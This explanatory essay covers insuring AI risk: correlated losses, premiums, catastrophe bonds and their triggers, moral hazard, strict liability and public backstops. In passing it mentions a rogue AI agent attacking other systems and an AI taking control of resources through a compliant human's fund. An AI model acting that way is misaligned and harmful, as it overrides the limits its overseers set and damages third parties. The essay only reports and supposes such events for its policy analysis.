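Insurers normally estimate the probability of a loss from past claims, but AI has a short record, which AI Frontiers calls the core problem in insuring it. Suppose insurers have watched AI agents for three years without seeing a catastrophic loss. If the yearly probability of such a loss were 63%, there would still be a 5% chance (0.37³) of seeing none in three years, so insurers could rule out only yearly probabilities above 63% with 95% confidence. A century without a catastrophic loss would lower that limit to 3%. Simulations can partly make up for the missing history, but only for failures that testers think to simulate.

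An insurer could tolerate an uncertain probability of loss if its customers' losses were independent. Losses from AI are unlikely to be independent, because thousands of businesses may rely on the same model. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports that insurers are especially worried about many related losses happening at once.

An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million, expects $100 million in claims a year whether or not the losses are independent. If they are independent, the total will rarely be far from $100 million, and $130 million will cover it in almost every year. If a single AI model's failure causes all the losses, the insurer has a 99% chance each year of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion.

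To promise that payment, the insurer needs about $10 billion of capital. If investors want an extra 6% a year for putting that capital at risk, it costs the insurer $600 million a year. Adding the $100 million of expected claims brings the total premium to $700 million, or $70,000 per customer. If losses were independent, the insurer would need only about $30 million of extra capital, and the premium would be about $10,200 per customer.

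| | Independent losses | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of loss for each customer | 1% a year | 1% a year |
| Expected claims | $100 million | $100 million |
| Claims in a very bad year | About $130 million | $10 billion |
| Premium per customer | About $10,200 | About $70,000 |
| Premium as a share of the payout | About 1% | 7% |

The premium is seven times as high in the second column, even though the probability is the same in both. An insurer that can't raise $10 billion, or whose customers won't pay $70,000, will exclude the risk.

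Unclear liability is another reason for insurers to avoid covering AI. Stewarts uses the Hugging Face attack as an example. The victim's cyber policy would probably pay, because such policies usually cover unauthorised access whoever or whatever is responsible. The company running the rogue agent has less protection, because its own cyber policy doesn't automatically cover attacks on other people's systems. Its professional-liability policy generally requires somebody to allege a wrongful act by the company, and an agent might do damage without an obvious human mistake.

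American law leaves more room for dispute. Section 230, a provision from 1996, largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. Moody's Analytics thinks AI companies may get less protection from it because their systems help create the content. Until courts decide such cases, an insurer has to estimate both the chance of an accident and the chance that its customer will have to pay for it.

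### What an exclusion shows about probability

An exclusion therefore shows that an insurer finds a risk hard to price or spread, which can be true even if the risk is unlikely. For example, many American insurers excluded terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and no attack in the United States came close to that scale in the next two decades. Cyber insurers now widely exclude state-sponsored attacks for similar reasons, since one attack could hit thousands of customers.

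AI exclusions are even harder to interpret because they apply to so many kinds of loss. An insurer that adopts CG 40 47 stops covering libel by a chatbot as well as deaths caused by an AI system. AIG told regulators in Illinois that it expected claims related to generative AI to increase, which could simply mean more lawsuits of ordinary size. Insurers are also eager to cover AI data centres, which Aon calls the industry's "biggest ever opportunity". This suggests that they don't expect AI to wreck the economy within a few years, but one-year policies on buildings are very little evidence of what they expect in the 2040s.

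### How a catastrophe bond works

Insurers use catastrophe bonds to pass on losses too large for them to hold. Investors in these bonds earn a high yield but risk losing their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* says the bonds typically cover natural disasters and cyberattacks, and proposes that AI developers sponsor them too.

Suppose a developer wants $300 million of protection for three years.

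1. The developer, known as the sponsor, sets up a separate company that issues the bond.
2. Investors pay $300 million for it. The new company puts the money in a trust, which holds safe assets such as Treasury bills.
3. Every year the investors receive the interest on those assets plus a coupon from the developer, which serves as the insurance premium.
4. If the trigger, the event named in the contract, occurs within three years, the trust pays the $300 million to the developer, and the investors lose it.
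5. If the trigger doesn't occur, the investors get their $300 million back, and the developer has spent the coupons without receiving anything.

The main advantage of a catastrophe bond over an ordinary policy is that its money is already held in a trust, whereas an insurer might go bankrupt after a huge disaster. The money would be useless after extinction, and a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity might leave nobody able to run the trust or redeem its Treasury bills.

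#### A bond on the panel's harm event

The 2026 expert panel's forecasts give a rough idea of what an AI bond might cost if its trigger were the panel's major AI harm event. The median expert gave that event a 62% chance by 2050, with half of that chance falling by 2035. This implies a 31% chance by the end of 2035, or roughly 4% a year.

If the investors lose everything when the event occurs, their expected loss is also about 4% of their money each year. They would want to earn more than that, and if they ask for three times the expected loss, the coupon is 12%, or $36 million a year. Reading the coupon as the yearly chance of a major harm event would therefore give three times the investors' real estimate. If the Treasury bills earn another 4%, the bond's total yield is 16%, and reading that as the yearly chance would give four times their estimate.

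Over three years, the investors have an 11.5% chance (1 − 0.96³) of losing the $300 million, so their expected loss is about $35 million. The developer expects to pay them about $104 million in coupons, less than the maximum of $108 million because payments stop if the event occurs. On average the investors gain $69 million, which the developer accepts because it would need the $300 million most after a disaster.

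The multiple of three is an assumption, and the coupon alone isn't enough to separate it from the probability. Investors would also ask for 12% if they thought the chance was 2% and wanted six times their expected loss, or if they thought it was 6% and wanted twice their expected loss. With a trigger nobody has priced before, the multiple could be large, because investors would want a higher return for not knowing the odds as well as for the risk of the event. The coupon is more useful as an upper limit on the probability, since investors who accept 12% almost certainly don't believe the yearly chance is 20%.

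The 4% is approximate, partly because multiplying medians doesn't give the median of the panelists' combined answers. In a hypothetical panel of three, the first member gives a 90% chance of a harm event by 2050 and thinks 20% of that chance falls by 2035. The second answers 62% and 50%, and the third 20% and 90%. The medians are 62% and 50%, which multiply to 31%, but the panelists' own probabilities for 2035 are 18%, 31% and 18%, with a median of 18%. The yearly risk may also change over time. The panel's forecast for 2031 implies a little over 3% a year until then, which would be the better figure for a three-year bond issued now.

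Because 50 deaths are enough to trigger the bond, its price would mostly reflect the risk of fairly small disasters. For an AI catastrophe, the experts' overall forecast for 2050 implies a risk of only about 0.09% a year, so a bond that paid three times the risk would have a coupon of less than 0.3%. Few investors would tie up their money and read a long contract for so little. If the least they would accept were 2%, the bond would pay 2% even if they all agreed with the experts, and anyone who took the coupon as the annual risk would put it more than twenty times too high.

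AI catastrophe bonds appear to exist only as proposals. AI Frontiers describes what developers could do, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a plan for insuring AI agents, lists the bonds among the instruments that catastrophic risks would require. Existing cyberattack bonds may already carry some AI risk. If a bond's trigger depends on the damage rather than the attacker, its investors could lose their money in an attack by rogue agents. Cyberattacks were among the harms the panel most often expected, so this overlap could be large. However, the coupon on a cyber bond would reflect the combined risk from AI and every other kind of attacker.

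#### Choosing the trigger

A reader of the AI Frontiers article thought it had skipped the hardest part, defining the trigger. A trigger based on court judgments requires deciding which kinds of lawsuit count. It could also take years to settle, and the investors' money might have to stay in the trust throughout.

Another option is a parametric trigger, which depends on a measurement instead of the sponsor's losses. A hurricane bond can use wind speed, for example. It is less clear what to measure when an AI takes control of resources, such as a fund in the name of a person who does whatever the AI wants. A trigger based on total damage across the industry avoids that question, but someone still has to decide how much of the damage AI caused.

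The obvious compromise is to tie payouts to events that are easy to verify, such as an outage that closes a certain number of hospitals for a week. This leaves basis risk, the chance that the bond pays when the developer has lost nothing, or fails to pay when it has lost heavily. The more easily outsiders can measure the trigger, the less closely it is likely to match the disasters people fear from AI. The price of a bond on hospital outages could give a fairly clean estimate of the probability of those outages, but it would probably be a poorer guide to the risk of AI catastrophe.

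### Moral hazard

An insured developer has less to lose from an accident and may take less care, a problem economists call moral hazard. The standard reply is that insurers and bond investors would charge dangerous developers more. AI Frontiers argues that catastrophe bonds priced this way could push developers to adopt tougher safety standards.

The amounts in the example make this look optimistic. Suppose better safety work cut a developer's yearly risk from 4% to 2%, and investors lowered the coupon from 12% to 6%. The developer would save $18 million a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, about 900 times as much. It wouldn't delay a model by even a week for so small a saving. A $30 billion bond would give a stronger incentive, worth $1.8 billion a year, provided investors could tell a safe laboratory from a dangerous one.

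Insurers might police AI better through the conditions they set than through the premiums they charge. They can refuse to cover a company that hasn't tested its model or limited what its agents can reach, and brokers interviewed for the Hindustan Times article said such conditions could help. But AI laboratories can go without insurance if the conditions are too strict, which is one argument for making it compulsory.

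David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested another use of insurance. If staff had reported a safety problem internally under the industry's voluntary agreement, an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover executives who were later sued. This would give executives a reason to fix problems, but also a reason to discourage reports.

### Compulsory insurance and liability without fault

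Limited liability gives developers a further reason to buy too little insurance. A company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can lose only $50 billion, so it has no financial reason to insure against the other $450 billion. It may also expect the government to help the victims. A law could require developers above a certain size to hold a minimum amount of cover.

The objection to mandatory insurance is that insurers do not sell enough of it. If a law required $10 billion of cover per laboratory when insurers offer a few hundred million, it would in effect ban the laboratories' products until the market grew. Legislators could make the law workable by setting the minimum at an amount insurers can supply and raising it over time, but for years the insurance would cover only a small fraction of the losses from a major harm event.

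The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has focused on liability instead. In July it published a model bill that would make developers of frontier models strictly liable, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. The bill would also void contracts that force others to cover a developer's liability, and would let victims sue up to six years after discovering an injury.

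Under strict liability, insurers would no longer have to guess whether a court will find fault, which is one reason they hesitate to offer cover. Developers would also have to pay damages more often, so premiums would probably rise. An analyst comparing premiums before and after such a law could easily mistake the increase for growing fear of accidents. Under any liability rule, a bankrupt company would still be unable to pay damages that exceed its assets.

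A proposal published by Lawfare addresses that problem by extending liability to the whole industry. If a frontier AI company caused more damage than it could pay for, its competitors would share the remaining cost. Each company would then have a reason to watch the others. Careful companies would object to paying for reckless ones, and a fair scheme would have to charge the careful ones less. A harder problem is that a disaster big enough to bankrupt one company would probably cut the value of the others, so they would be least able to pay when the law required it.

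*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests a mutual, an insurer that the developers would own together. If five of them contributed $2 billion each, the mutual could pay out $10 billion, far more than insurers now offer any of them but only a tenth of the damage threshold for a major harm event. The owners would understand the technology they were insuring, but they would also set their own premiums and share an interest in describing AI as safe.

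### Public backstops

Losses too large for the industry to pay would fall on the government or the victims. Some industry officials have asked for a federal backstop, under which the government agrees in advance to pay losses above a certain level. The United States did this for terrorism in 2002, after insurers had withdrawn coverage. It has used a layered system for nuclear power since 1957. Reactor operators buy private insurance, all of them contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, and the law limits their total liability.

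A similar system for AI could combine compulsory private insurance for the first losses, an industry pool for the next layer and federal money for the largest. Supporters can point out that the government would probably pay after a disaster anyway, and that by promising to pay in advance it can charge a fee and set safety conditions. Critics can reply that a government eager to win a technological race might set the fee too low and rarely enforce the conditions, which would leave taxpayers subsidising the most dangerous models.

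A backstop would also make premiums less informative about risk. In the earlier example, 10,000 customers relied on one model with a 1% yearly chance of causing $10 billion in losses. If the government paid everything above $1 billion, private insurers would expect only $10 million a year in claims and $60 million in capital costs. The premium would fall from $70,000 per customer to $7,000, below each customer's expected loss of $10,000, even though the chance of failure would still be 1%.
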